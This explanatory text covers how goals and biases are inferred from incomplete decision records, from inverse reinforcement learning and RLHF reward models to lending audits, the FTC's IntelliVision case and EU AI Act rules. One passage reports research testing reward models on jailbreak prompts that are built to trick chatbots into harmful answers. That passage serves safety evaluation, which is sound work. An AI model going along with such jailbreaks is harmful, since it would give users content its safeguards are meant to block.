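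They tested these methods on 12 kinds of simulated agent, which moved around grids containing rewards and penalties. Some agents were rational, while others had biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and half of the 12 also acted noisily. The table shows how much reward a rational agent would collect by pursuing the inferred goals, as a share of the maximum possible.

| How the method models the planner | Average share of maximum reward |
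|---|---|
| Learns it from tasks with known goals | 89.5% |
| Learns it, starting from a rational planner | 86.4% |
| Assumes noisy rationality | 79.7% |
| Assumes perfect rationality | 67.0% |
| Learns it with no starting assumption | 2.6% |

The last method predicted behaviour best, even though the goals it inferred were almost worthless. When the agent was rational and the grids were new, it predicted 72.4% of actions correctly, compared with 63.6% for the method that started from a rational planner. Accurate predictions of what people do are therefore not evidence that a model has correctly inferred what they want.

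All five methods used a neural network that only approximates planning. When the researchers used an almost exact model of rational planning instead, the goals they inferred for the rational agent earned 98.1% of the maximum reward, against 86.9% with a planner learned from known goals. They concluded that the precision lost by approximating planning outweighs the benefit of learning biases. Their full results are more favourable to learning, because the near-exact model did better on all six agents without noise but worse on five of the six noisy ones, and averaged only 71.9% overall.

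A bank could try something similar by giving officers old applications whose outcomes it knows and paying them for each correct forecast. It could then check their errors to see whether they underrate self-employed applicants. The bank would have to assume that officers want the payment and make the same mistakes in their normal work. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people may have different biases in different tasks, and they did not test their methods on real people. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) also lists several studies in which learning how people fall short of rationality can improve estimates of their goals.

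### How much error in the behavioural model is tolerable

In practice, most researchers choose a behavioural model, which specifies how goals lead to behaviour, and infer the reward function from that. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the three most common ones. The first is perfect rationality. The second, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that people choose better actions more often:

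P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

A higher β means more consistent choices. In the third model, people trade reward off against keeping their choices random.

If one of the two noisy models is correct, the remaining ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment stays the same, because all the reward functions that fit the behaviour rank every possible policy in the same order. Under perfect rationality, the reward functions that fit have the same best policies but can rank the others differently.

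The ambiguity can become serious when the environment changes. Suppose an officer's choices show that a loan with a 10% risk of default is worth 0.5 to them. They might value a repaid loan at 1 and a default at −4, since 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5. But they could instead value a repaid loan at 0 and a default at 5. If the default risk rises to 30%, the loan is worth −0.5 under the first pair of values and 1.5 under the second. Skalse and Abate prove that after any change in how actions lead to outcomes, however small, some reward functions that fit the old behaviour are as far apart as their measure allows. Observing behaviour in several environments can reduce this ambiguity if the behavioural model is correct.

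The perfect rationality model tolerates no error, but the Boltzmann model tolerates some kinds. If β is wrong, the inferred rewards are all too large or too small by the same factor. Suppose an officer approves 80% of one type of applicant and 60% of another, and refusals are worth 0. Under Boltzmann rationality, a loan to the first type is worth about 3.4 times as much as one to the second, whatever β is. If the observer only needs to identify the best actions, the Boltzmann model also works for anyone who takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. It fails for an officer who usually refuses profitable self-employed applicants.

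None of the three models is robust to even slight errors about how actions lead to outcomes or how quickly people discount future rewards. Such errors can put the inferred reward function at least 0.5 from the true one on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Small errors in the observed behaviour can have a similar effect, although the proof relies on people who are almost indifferent between all outcomes. These are worst-case results, so they do not show how often large errors occur. The Google Maps project suggests the method can still be useful for a narrow task. But *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that a wrong behavioural model still produces a well-defined reward function, which may not be the person's own, so a developer might not notice the mistake.

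The noise can have more than one explanation. Rawat and Rust note that economists arrive at much the same formula by assuming that people choose optimally but have information the analyst lacks. In the lending example, group A applicants all have the same file, and the officer approves 60% of them. A developer who treats the refusals as random mistakes might approve everyone, but in World 1, where the officer acts on an unrecorded good sign, 30% of the additional borrowers would default. A person's beliefs about the world are also only partly identifiable from behaviour, a problem that *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines.

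### Knowing the bias but not the goal

Even an accurate model of someone's bias may not be enough to correct for it. Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) studies hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward *t* steps away has a weight such as 1/(1 + *t*). This fits human behaviour better than the usual assumption of a constant discount rate, and it can make people change their minds as time passes.

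In one example, buying a gym membership is worth −1, exercising −16 and the later benefits 30. Before buying, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person buys the membership. Once they have it, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home instead.

A second person might get 1 from having a membership, −1 from exercising and nothing from the benefits, and would also buy the membership and go home. If neither person foresees a change of mind, both put the same value on each option at each step, so even their random mistakes would follow the same pattern. With a constant discount of 10% per step, only the first person would be better off exercising. An assistant that knew exactly how both people discount the future still could not tell from their choices which of them to encourage to exercise. Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of ambiguity arises in nearly all environments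 where every sequence of actions has a limited length.

The ambiguity matters less to a developer who only wants to reproduce behaviour. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), for example, looks for a reward function that approximately preserves how the players act, rather than the exact one. But a bank that wants to correct its officers' mistakes needs to know what counts as a mistake. It can set the goal itself, such as making profitable loans within the law, instead of inferring it from the officers' decisions. To measure those decisions against the goal, it will still need evidence about whether refused applicants would have repaid.

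## Preference data for language models when the rater's purpose is not recorded

Nobody has a formula for a good chatbot answer, so developers show people a prompt and two answers and ask which answer they prefer. They use many such choices to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

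Preference ratings record human decisions, and they have gaps like those in a loan file. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), the available datasets typically contain the prompt, the two answers and the choice, often with a time stamp and sometimes with a code for the rater. They rarely show how long the rater had been working or what the rater had just read. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that strain may change which answers raters reward, and that the effect may not average out when raters share working conditions. They propose ways to test this but have not measured it.

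The records usually also lack the rater's purpose, meaning what the rater wanted the answer to achieve.

### Fitting scores to choices

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula. If the two answers have scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, then:

P(rater prefers answer 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)))

This is the Boltzmann model of noisy choice applied to two options. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scored answer's chance to 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of −log P(recorded choice). If 73 of 100 raters prefer answer 1, its fitted lead is about one point. The choices can determine only the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt.

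Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give conditions under which these differences also predict choices that nobody has made yet. Two of them matter most when the rater's purpose is unrecorded: the prompt and answers a person sees must be unrelated to that person's tastes, and every kind of comparison must have some chance of being rated.

### Confounding by purpose

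The first condition fails easily when people rate answers to their own prompts. Suppose that a medical chatbot has equal numbers of doctors and lay users. Whatever the question, 80% of doctors and 30% of lay users prefer a technical answer to a plain one. Doctors write 90% of the questions about drug interactions and 10% of the questions about colds. The developer, who does not know who is a doctor, sees these shares preferring the technical answer:

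Drug interactions: 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75%

Colds: 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 30% = 35%

A reward model fitted to these choices will score technical answers about drug interactions higher than plain ones, although 70% of lay users who ask about drug interactions want a plain answer. The same records would arise if doctors and lay users had identical tastes and 75% of each group wanted technical answers on this topic. The developer cannot tell from the records which explanation is right.

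Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call it confounding when the user's purpose or expertise affects both the prompt and the choice. Guerdan and colleagues consider human annotation free of confounding, which assumes that someone other than the rater decides what the rater sees. *Decoding Alignment*, a 2025 survey of how developers train language models, notes that OpenAI's 2022 prompt data came mainly from its customers, and that it is unclear how the company collected comparisons from them.

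The developer could remove the confounding by randomly assigning questions to doctors and lay users. If tastes depend only on expertise, 55% would then prefer the technical answer to both kinds of question. If they depend only on the topic, the shares would stay at 75% and 35%. The developer could therefore tell which explanation is right. Averaging people with different purposes would remain a separate problem, because a figure of 55% describes neither doctors nor lay users.

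### Averaging over hidden context

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. It includes who the rater is, what they were asked to judge and how they make mistakes.

In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college admissions assistant on its customers' choices. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of customers lose 1 point of value from an answer that mentions the grant, and the other 20% gain 20 points. The average effect is a gain of 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points, but 80% of choices favour answers that omit the grant, so the reward model gives answers that mention it lower scores. If low-income customers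 gained only 1 point, the choices would be the same, but the average effect would be a loss of 0.6 points. They prove that no method can always recover even the order of average values from such comparisons, however many there are.

They also prove that if the developer compares all pairs of answers equally often, the reward model instead learns to rank them by Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks a rival below it. For a chatbot, an answer's Borda count is the share of comparisons it wins.

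*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three equally common types of reader. The table shows how much each type values each summary, and the share of comparisons each summary wins if readers always choose the summary they value more and split ties evenly.

| Summary | Likes long | Likes short | Slightly prefers medium | Average value | Comparisons won |
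|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 42% |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 67% |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 42% |

The medium summary wins most often, although it has the lowest average value and only one type of reader likes it best. With the noisy Bradley-Terry choices that Shirali and colleagues assume, it still wins most often, but by less than a percentage point.

The ranking also depends on which answers the developer compares. Shirali and colleagues estimated preferences from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center opinion surveys, then varied how often each option appeared in comparisons. This could change the ranking for 306 questions and the top choice for 136. More data would not help, because the Borda count changes with the mix of comparisons.

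Averaging does not always cause problems. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the reward model ranks answers by their average value if hidden context adds independent random variation of the same kind to each answer. Ordinary carelessness might do this, but a rater's purpose usually doesn't, because it raises the value of some answers and lowers the value of others.

### Mixing helpfulness and harmlessness

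In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, raters chose the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. If a developer trains one reward model on both halves without labeling which is which, the rater's purpose is a clear case of hidden context.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness half of the preference data preferred the harmful answer to a safe one for 3.7% of these prompts, compared with 52.4% for a model trained only on the helpfulness half and 25.1% for a model trained on both.

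Their method predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They measure how much of the variation in scores the answers explain, where 1 means all of it. One version of the method gave 0.89 for the helpfulness half, 0.77 for the harmlessness half and 0.53 for the combined data. The lower figure for the combined data showed that something was missing, although the method had no information about what it was. Another version, using the low end of each answer's range, scored the harmful answer higher for only 13.4% of the jailbreaks. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model trained on both halves.

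A wide range of scores is a useful warning, but it does not show whether raters had different purposes, different tastes or trouble deciding. The range is also hard to estimate from pairwise choices. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that these choices do not determine the mean and variance of each score when scores are modelled as normal distributions. For example, the model predicts the same choices if one response leads by 1 on average with a spread of 1, or by 2 with a spread of 2.

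### When purpose and prompt coincide

In HH-RLHF, the raters' purpose was also correlated with the type of prompt. Those judging helpfulness mostly saw requests for assistance, and those judging harmlessness mostly saw attempts to draw out harmful content. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used this correlation to study confounding. They wanted to predict, for example, which answer a person who cares about helpfulness would choose for a prompt from the harmlessness half.

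They used a version of the dataset to which Siththaranjan and colleagues had added synthetic labels, so that every comparison had one choice for each purpose. From this they built six training sets of 30,000 comparisons. In the first, every prompt matched the rater's purpose, as in the original data. In the last, half the prompts matched, so the prompt revealed nothing about the purpose.

They trained three reward models on each set. The basic model took the purpose as an extra input. The two-headed model converted the prompt and answer into a set of numbers, then scored those numbers with a separate component for each purpose. The adversarial model added a component trained to guess the purpose from those numbers, as in the adversarial removal of group information. This was meant to stop the model from relying on the kind of prompt.

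| Training prompts that match the purpose | Basic, mismatched test | Two-headed, mismatched test | Adversarial, mismatched test | Adversarial, matched test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 68.4% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 68.4% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 67.9% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% | 67.6% |
| 60% | 59.6% | 62.4% | 63.0% | 67.3% |
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 66.3% |

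When purpose and prompt coincided completely in the training data, all three models scored below 55% accuracy on mismatched prompts, where guessing gives 50%. The adversarial model was the worst of the three, although it was the best on matched prompts. A developer who tested only on data like the training data would have seen an accuracy of 68.4% and no sign of a problem.

Adding 3,000 mismatched examples to the training set raised the adversarial model's accuracy on mismatched prompts by 5.4 points, and another 12,000 raised it by a further 4.8 points. Its accuracy on matched prompts fell by only 2.1 points over the whole range. The model's design mattered most when mismatched examples were present but scarce.

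All three models received each rater's purpose during training and testing, but they still failed when raters with a given purpose had judged only one kind of prompt. Recording the good sign in World 1 would leave a similar gap, because the officer never lent to anyone without it.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge that developers cannot directly observe real users' purposes, but they do not resolve the case where the purpose is unrecorded. Their remedies would not work there, because a developer could not train a separate component for each purpose, train the adversary to predict the purpose, or measure how often prompts and purposes matched. The choices on mismatched prompts were also synthetic, so the accuracies measure how well the models predict those labels, and real people might choose differently.

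### When good qualities go together

A second experiment by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar had no confounding. It used UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores answers for truthfulness and for following instructions. The researchers generated the preferences themselves, giving truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction-following three quarters. The reward models received the texts and the resulting choices but not the two scores.

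An answer that is better on both qualities wins whatever the weights are, so only pairs in which each answer is better on one quality carry information about them. If the differences in the two scores are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the share of such pairs is ½ − arcsin(ρ)/π, which falls from 50% when ρ is 0 to 14% when ρ is 0.9.

| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar data | Accuracy on shifted data | Gap |
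|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% | 4.8 points |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% | 6.3 points |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% | 8.1 points |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% | 9.8 points |

The shifted test contained only pairs in which the qualities conflict. Such pairs may be harder to judge, which could explain the gap even with no correlation in training. But the gap doubled as the correlation rose, and the correlation in the full UltraFeedback dataset is 0.63.

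Enough additional comparisons could fix this shortage of informative data. If the correlation were perfect, however, no number of comparisons would reveal the weights.

### Removing a bias with a name

Much of the work on debiasing reward models deals with biases that researchers can name and measure, such as a preference for long answers. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes several remedies for length bias. Developers can balance the training data so that preferred answers are not longer than rejected ones, subtract a length penalty from the reward, or train separate scores for length and quality and discard the length score.

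Naming the artefact makes these remedies possible and testable. For example, a developer can pad an answer with empty sentences and check whether its score rises. But the developer still has to decide how much length should matter. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that summaries and creative writing have different ideal lengths. Someone who asked for a thorough explanation may have a good reason to choose the longer answer, and a correction that removes every effect of length would discard that preference too.

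Ng and colleagues want a guarantee that covers any named bias. They assume that hidden features, such as topic, accuracy and tone, generate the text, and that the text contains enough information to recover them. They also assume that the developer has recorded a stand-in for the bias, such as length. Their first theorem shows that the developer can then isolate all the information in the features that are statistically independent of the stand-in. The stand-in must take at least two values, and changing it must noticeably change the distribution of the other features. A reward model trained only on the isolated information cannot respond to the bias.

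The guarantee depends heavily on the theorem's definition of bias, which counts any feature related to the stand-in as spurious. If accurate answers tend to be longer, accuracy is related to length, so the method can discard accuracy without violating the guarantee. The theorem therefore protects legitimate preferences only if they are unrelated to the named artefact.

In one test, Ng and colleagues inserted the phrase "Yes, you are right" into training answers so that it usually accompanied the preferred one. They then weakened or reversed this link in the test data. In the worst case, their reward model was right 63% of the time, compared with 47% for an ordinary one and 54% for a rival method. In another test, they selected shoe reviews so that the positive ones mentioned colour and the negative ones mentioned size. Their model's worst-case accuracy was 60%, compared with 31% for the ordinary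 model and 34% for the rival method. These are clear improvements, though still not far above guessing. The researchers had also created each bias themselves, so they knew which one to remove.

### Removing a bias without a name

The second theorem needs no stand-in. It uses differences between raters, so the developer must know which rater made each choice. Suppose one rater rewards accuracy and length, a second accuracy and flattery, and a third accuracy and a formal tone. By the theorem, the developer can isolate the features that every rater uses, in this case only accuracy, if each rater's score is a weighted sum of features and the features and weights vary enough.

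To conclude that these shared features are the legitimate ones, Ng and colleagues add two assumptions:

- every rater takes every legitimate feature into account
- no illegitimate feature influences every rater

If all three raters also preferred a confident tone, the method would treat confidence as a legitimate reason for preferring a response. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that a bias everyone shares is indistinguishable from a true preference. De-Arteaga and colleagues give a similar warning about learning from experts who agree. Raters recruited, trained and paid in the same way by one company may well share a bias.

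The other assumption, that every rater uses the features worth keeping, fails when raters have different purposes. In HH-RLHF, a rater who was asked only about helpfulness may ignore whether an answer is harmful. The method would then discard harmlessness together with the biases, because not every rater uses it. Ng and colleagues tested only the version in which the bias is named, so there is no experimental evidence on how well the version without a named bias works.

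Training several reward models and combining their scores also avoids the need to identify the bias. Ng and colleagues cite earlier work which found that this reduces the problem but does not eliminate it, because models trained on the same choices often make the same errors.

### What more informative ratings would reveal

Developers can collect ratings that reveal more about the raters. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) works out what developers can infer from different kinds of rating. Suppose raters split evenly between two answers. Each rater might be choosing at random, half might firmly prefer one answer and half the other, or nobody might have a preference but the form requires a choice. Developers can't distinguish these three cases using anonymous forced choices alone.

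Asking the same person twice reveals lasting disagreement between people. In the first and third cases, two ratings differ half the time, whether they come from one person or two. In the second, ratings from two people differ half the time, but two ratings from the same person never differ. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the amount of lasting disagreement is twice the gap between the rate at which two people's ratings differ and the rate at which one person's do. A "no preference" button distinguishes the third case from the other two, so a developer needs both the button and repeated questions to tell all three apart.

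Experiments on synthetic data confirmed this result: anonymous choices alone did little better than chance at picking the right response to disagreement. The proof assumes that a person's two ratings are independent after accounting for the person's lasting tastes. Real raters may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make a random choice look like a firm preference.

Lasting disagreement could still come from different purposes, tastes or prejudices. Saravanan and colleagues make the related point that such disagreement does not always reflect a difference in values that a chatbot should respect.

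Linking ratings to raters can also improve the reward model. Shirali and colleagues relabelled HH-RLHF with three simulated types of rater, one preferring long texts, one short and one medium. A reward model trained on anonymous choices agreed with the average of the three types' values in 89.6% of test cases, compared with 93.9% for one trained only on choices that all three types agreed on. The researchers knew each rater's type because they had simulated the raters. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices alone do not identify hidden types of rater, and that identifying them requires rankings of at least three answers.

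*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reviews statistical models that adjust the scores using recorded information about each rater, such as demographics. In the medical example, if raters' occupations were recorded, the developer could score answers separately for doctors and lay users. Demographic information is a weaker proxy for purpose when one person has several purposes, such as a doctor who asks one question for a patient and another for a research paper.

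### Asking for reasons and randomising prompts

A developer can also ask raters why they chose an answer. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) trained reward models on choices between two examples of an agent's behaviour, along with short reasons for those choices, such as "avoids collisions". When the test conditions differed from training, these models were up to 1.5 times as accurate as the alternatives. The study did not involve chatbot answers, where reasons may be harder to put into a few words. A stated reason can also be a justification the rater thought of afterwards, as with an officer's notes.

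The way developers ask for ratings can change the answers. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, had people compare short clips of a vehicle moving around a grid for points. Training people to judge the clips in a particular way changed their choices, and in some settings changing only the wording of the question did too, although the points stayed the same. Developers should keep the exact question and instructions with the ratings. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes that developers choose and instruct raters in strikingly different ways and often don't explain why.

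Kobalczyk and van der Schaar regard randomised collection as the gold standard, in which the developer draws prompts from a common pool and assigns them at random to a representative group of people. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents Community Alignment, a dataset that meets part of this standard because at least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts. Researchers can therefore compare different people's choices on the same prompt. However, shared prompts are not enough to remove confounding if people can choose which ones they rate.

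Randomisation requires people to judge answers to questions they would never have asked. A lay user may not notice that a technical answer about drug interactions is wrong, and would have to guess what someone asking that question needs. A developer could limit this problem by letting people write most of their own prompts and assigning the rest at random. The results with 10% mismatched prompts suggest that even a small share of random prompts could help, but those models were given the raters' purposes. To test this directly, researchers could ask real people to state their purpose, assign them prompts at random, and check whether a reward model trained on self-written prompts predicts their choices.

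## When to report that the bias cannot be determined

A chatbot developer that never recorded raters' purposes and a bank that never recorded its officers' reasons will both have to tell someone, perhaps a customer, a regulator or a court, what they know about the bias in their data. Usually they know only a range of possible values for that bias. If the range is wide enough, the accurate report is that the bias cannot be determined from the evidence they have.

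### An order of work

An auditor can work in five steps:

1. Name the exact quantity, including whose decisions it describes.
2. List the information available from outside the records.
3. Compute the worst-case bounds.
4. Add assumptions one at a time, noting how much each narrows the range.
5. Report the breakdown point of each conclusion.

In the lending example, suppose the auditor wants to measure the officer's differential treatment of group B. The officer approved 40% of the group. The differential treatment is the share the officer would have approved if the same people had belonged to group A, with all else relevant unchanged, minus that 40%. It is 0 percentage points in World 1, where the officer acts on an unrecorded good sign, and 20 percentage points in World 2, where the officer favours group A.

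Outside information might include how the bank assigns applications, whether officers speak to applicants, and when they write their notes. For each item, the auditor should record who supplied it and how that person knows. This example assumes that the bank has no useful information to provide.

Nobody saw how the officer would have treated group B's applicants as members of group A, so the share approved could have been anything from 0% to 100%. The worst-case bounds on differential treatment are therefore −40 to +60 points, where a negative number means that the officer favoured group B. The auditor then adds assumptions:

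| Assumption added | Possible differential treatment |
|---|---|
| None | −40 to +60 points |
| Refused applicants are 1 to 3 times as risky as approved ones | −40 to +60 points |
| The groups differ by at most 30 points in unrecorded reasons | −10 to +50 points |
| They differ by at most 10 points | +10 to +30 points |
| They do not differ | +20 points |

The assumption about risk considerably narrowed the range for default in earlier sections, but it does not help here because it concerns whether refused applicants would have defaulted, not how the officer would have treated them.

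The later rows use a sensitivity parameter, *s*, which limits how much the groups can differ in how common any unrecorded reason or combination of reasons is. The officer approved 60% of group A. If the groups differ by at most *s* points, the officer would have approved between 60 − *s* and 60 + *s* percent of group B's applicants had they been in group A. Differential treatment is then between 20 − *s* and 20 + *s* points, within the worst-case bounds.

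The conclusion that the officer favoured group A therefore has a breakdown point of 20 points. In World 1 the good sign is exactly 20 points more common in group A, which is just enough to remove the conclusion. Signed contracts could be distributed quite differently from incomes, so an auditor may not be able to infer that a difference this large is unlikely from the fact that the groups have the same recorded characteristics.

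### Deciding what the range supports

Before computing anything, the auditor should also decide how much differential treatment would be serious. Suppose the threshold is 5 points in either direction. If the strongest defensible assumptions give a range of 10 to 30 points, the auditor can report serious bias of uncertain size. If they give a range of −3 to +4, the auditor can report that any bias is small. If they give a range of 2 to 9, the auditor can report that there is some bias, but not whether it is serious.

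The auditor should report that the bias is not identifiable to any useful degree when every defensible set of assumptions still allows both no bias and serious bias, such as a range of −10 to +50 points. The auditor should also check that the range is not wide because of a small sample, since more records of the same kind would then narrow it.

Assuming that the officer applied a single standard to everybody gives a bias of 0 points, while assuming that the file contains everything the officer knew gives 20 points. These assumptions are incompatible, but both can be defensible. If the auditor has no good reason to prefer either, the report should give both estimates, because giving only one would hide how much the result depends on the assumption.

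### Claims from weakest to strongest

Stronger claims about a model or its training data need evidence of a different kind, and not just more of the same evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Does the lending example support it? |
|---|---|---|
| "The model approves equal shares of both groups on recorded data" | A count of the model's approvals | Yes, for the model that approves half of each group |
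| "The officer's differential treatment was at most 30 points, unless the groups differ by more than 10 points in unrecorded reasons" | A sensitivity analysis with a stated parameter | Yes |
| "The officer's differential treatment was between 10 and 30 points" | Outside evidence that the groups differ by no more than 10 points | No |
| "Differential treatment has been removed" | Evidence of how much there was, and that the new model does not reproduce it directly or through proxies | No |

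The second claim is true in both worlds, but in World 1 the groups differ by 20 points, so the exception applies and the claim sets no limit. Readers therefore need both the number and the exception.

Claiming that a model removed bias means claiming both that the earlier decisions were biased and that the model is not. A bank that replaces its officer with a model that gives every applicant a 50% chance can show from the code that the model treats both groups alike. It cannot say that it removed the officer's bias, because the officer may have treated them alike too. When a model uses more inputs, it is also harder to show that the model itself is unbiased. It might have learned to mark down a neighbourhood because officers disliked the people who live there, or because of a real risk that the file does not describe.

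An accurate statement from the bank in the lending example could read:

> Our officer approved 60% of group A and 40% of group B, and no recorded characteristic explains the difference. We cannot determine from our records how much of this 20-point gap came from differential treatment. If the groups were alike in every unrecorded respect, all of it did. If legitimate unrecorded reasons for approval were 20 points more common in group A, none of it may have. Our new model approves half of each group, but we do not know whether this corrects a past bias. If refused applicants are one to three times as risky as approved ones, we expect 100 to 200 defaults per 1,000 loans. If we assume nothing about their risk, the number could be anywhere from 50 to 550. We could narrow these ranges by lending to a random sample of the people we would otherwise refuse.

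The statement is longer and harder to market than "our model is debiased", but it gives a regulator something to check and a customer a reason to ask for the experiment.

### The case against IntelliVision

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has acted against a company for claiming that its software was free of bias. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, IntelliVision sold facial recognition software for products such as home security systems. Between late 2018 and early 2024, its website advertised "zero gender or racial bias" and training on millions of faces. The FTC alleged that the company trained the software on images of about 100,000 people and then generated variants of those images.

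IntelliVision had submitted its algorithms to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that tests facial recognition. In NIST's tests, error rates differed by sex and region of birth. The FTC also alleged that IntelliVision had no testing of its own to support the claim of zero bias.

The company settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC approved the final order 5-0 in January 2025. The FTC's *Decision and Order* bars IntelliVision from claiming that its facial recognition lacks bias unless it has "competent and reliable testing" to back this up. Qualified people must conduct the tests objectively, using methods that experts generally accept as accurate. The company must also document anything that calls the results into question. A lender under a similar order would presumably have to keep a sensitivity analysis showing that even a weak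 unrecorded variable would invalidate its claim.

The bias in this case was much easier to measure than bias in a lender's records. A face-matching system decides whether two photographs show the same person, and a tester who knows who is in the photographs knows the right answer. NIST can therefore compute error rates for every group without guessing any outcomes. A bank cannot run the same kind of test on its past records because it does not know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. IntelliVision could have obtained the missing evidence by ordinary testing, but a lender might test its model carefully and still be unable to support the claim.

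The FTC's complaint against IntelliVision did not define "bias". Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, wrote that unequal error rates are not necessarily the only or best definition, and that others might consider the developers' intentions or whether a disparity reflects real differences. But IntelliVision had used the word without explaining it, so in Ferguson's view the company had to substantiate every reasonable interpretation, and a reasonable customer could take "zero bias" to mean equal error rates.

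This is one commissioner's reasoning, and the order binds only IntelliVision. The reasoning would be demanding if applied to lending, because customers could reasonably take "unbiased credit model" to mean equal approval rates, equal error rates or no differential treatment, and the bank in the lending example could substantiate only the first. Advertising equal approval rates without using the word "unbiased" would be safer.

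### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act sets rules for AI systems according to their risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists software that sorts job applications and some credit scoring among the high-risk uses. Article 10 of the Act covers the data that developers use to train and test such systems. Its wording, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires data governance practices that include:

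- formulating assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent"
- examining the data for possible biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination
- taking appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases
- identifying data gaps that prevent compliance, and how to address them.

The data must also be sufficiently representative and, according to CMS's *EU AI Act questions and answers*, as free of errors and as complete as possible for the system's purpose.

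None of these requirements mentions unrecorded variables, confounding or unobserved outcomes, and none requires bounds or a breakdown point. The closest are the requirements on assumptions and data gaps, under which a careful lender could state what it assumes about refused applicants and list their missing outcomes. But a lender could also compare approval rates, equalise them and describe that as mitigation. Whether a regulator would accept this may depend on standards and guidance outside the Article.

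The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to postpone the high-risk requirements, including Article 10, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The changes took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

The amendments also added Article 4a, which replaces an earlier provision on sensitive personal data. It allows developers of high-risk systems to process such data, for example on ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. The European Parliament and Council extended this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other AI systems, but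 did not require them to look for bias.

Article 4a therefore addresses only missing group membership. It might allow a bank that now estimates ethnicity from surnames and addresses to collect it directly. But in the lending example, the bank knows every applicant's group and still cannot tell the two worlds apart.

The conditions in Article 4a require an organisation to delete the sensitive data when it has corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Suppose a bank equalises its approval rates, declares the bias corrected and deletes the data on ethnicity. If experimental loans later suggest that the officers had good reasons for their decisions, the bank may no longer be able to check the correction. Within the retention period, the bank would do better to treat the bias as unresolved until it has evidence about the refused applicants.

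### Acting before the answer is known

A bank has to keep lending even when it doesn't know whether its officers were biased. It can use a robust policy, which gives the best result in the worst case that the analyst's assumptions allow. Rambachan and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a correct cap on the unrecorded variable, a simple cutoff on their cautious credit score approaches this best worst-case result. However, the score can carry past discrimination forward.

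Another option is deferral, in which an algorithm decides some cases and passes others to people who can see the unrecorded variable U. In *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning*, Gao and Yin jointly train a rule that assigns cases and a policy for the cases the algorithm keeps. The analyst caps U's influence with the marginal sensitivity model. The method then looks for the rule and policy with the largest worst-case improvement over an existing policy, counting the cost of people's time.

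Gao and Yin show that a case should go to a person when that person's expected loss plus the cost of the decision is lower than the algorithm's expected loss. They also prove that, if the cap is correct and there is enough data, a system that beats the existing policy in the worst case will actually beat it. In another version, each person can have a different cap, so a bank could send a builder's application to the officer who knows the building trade.

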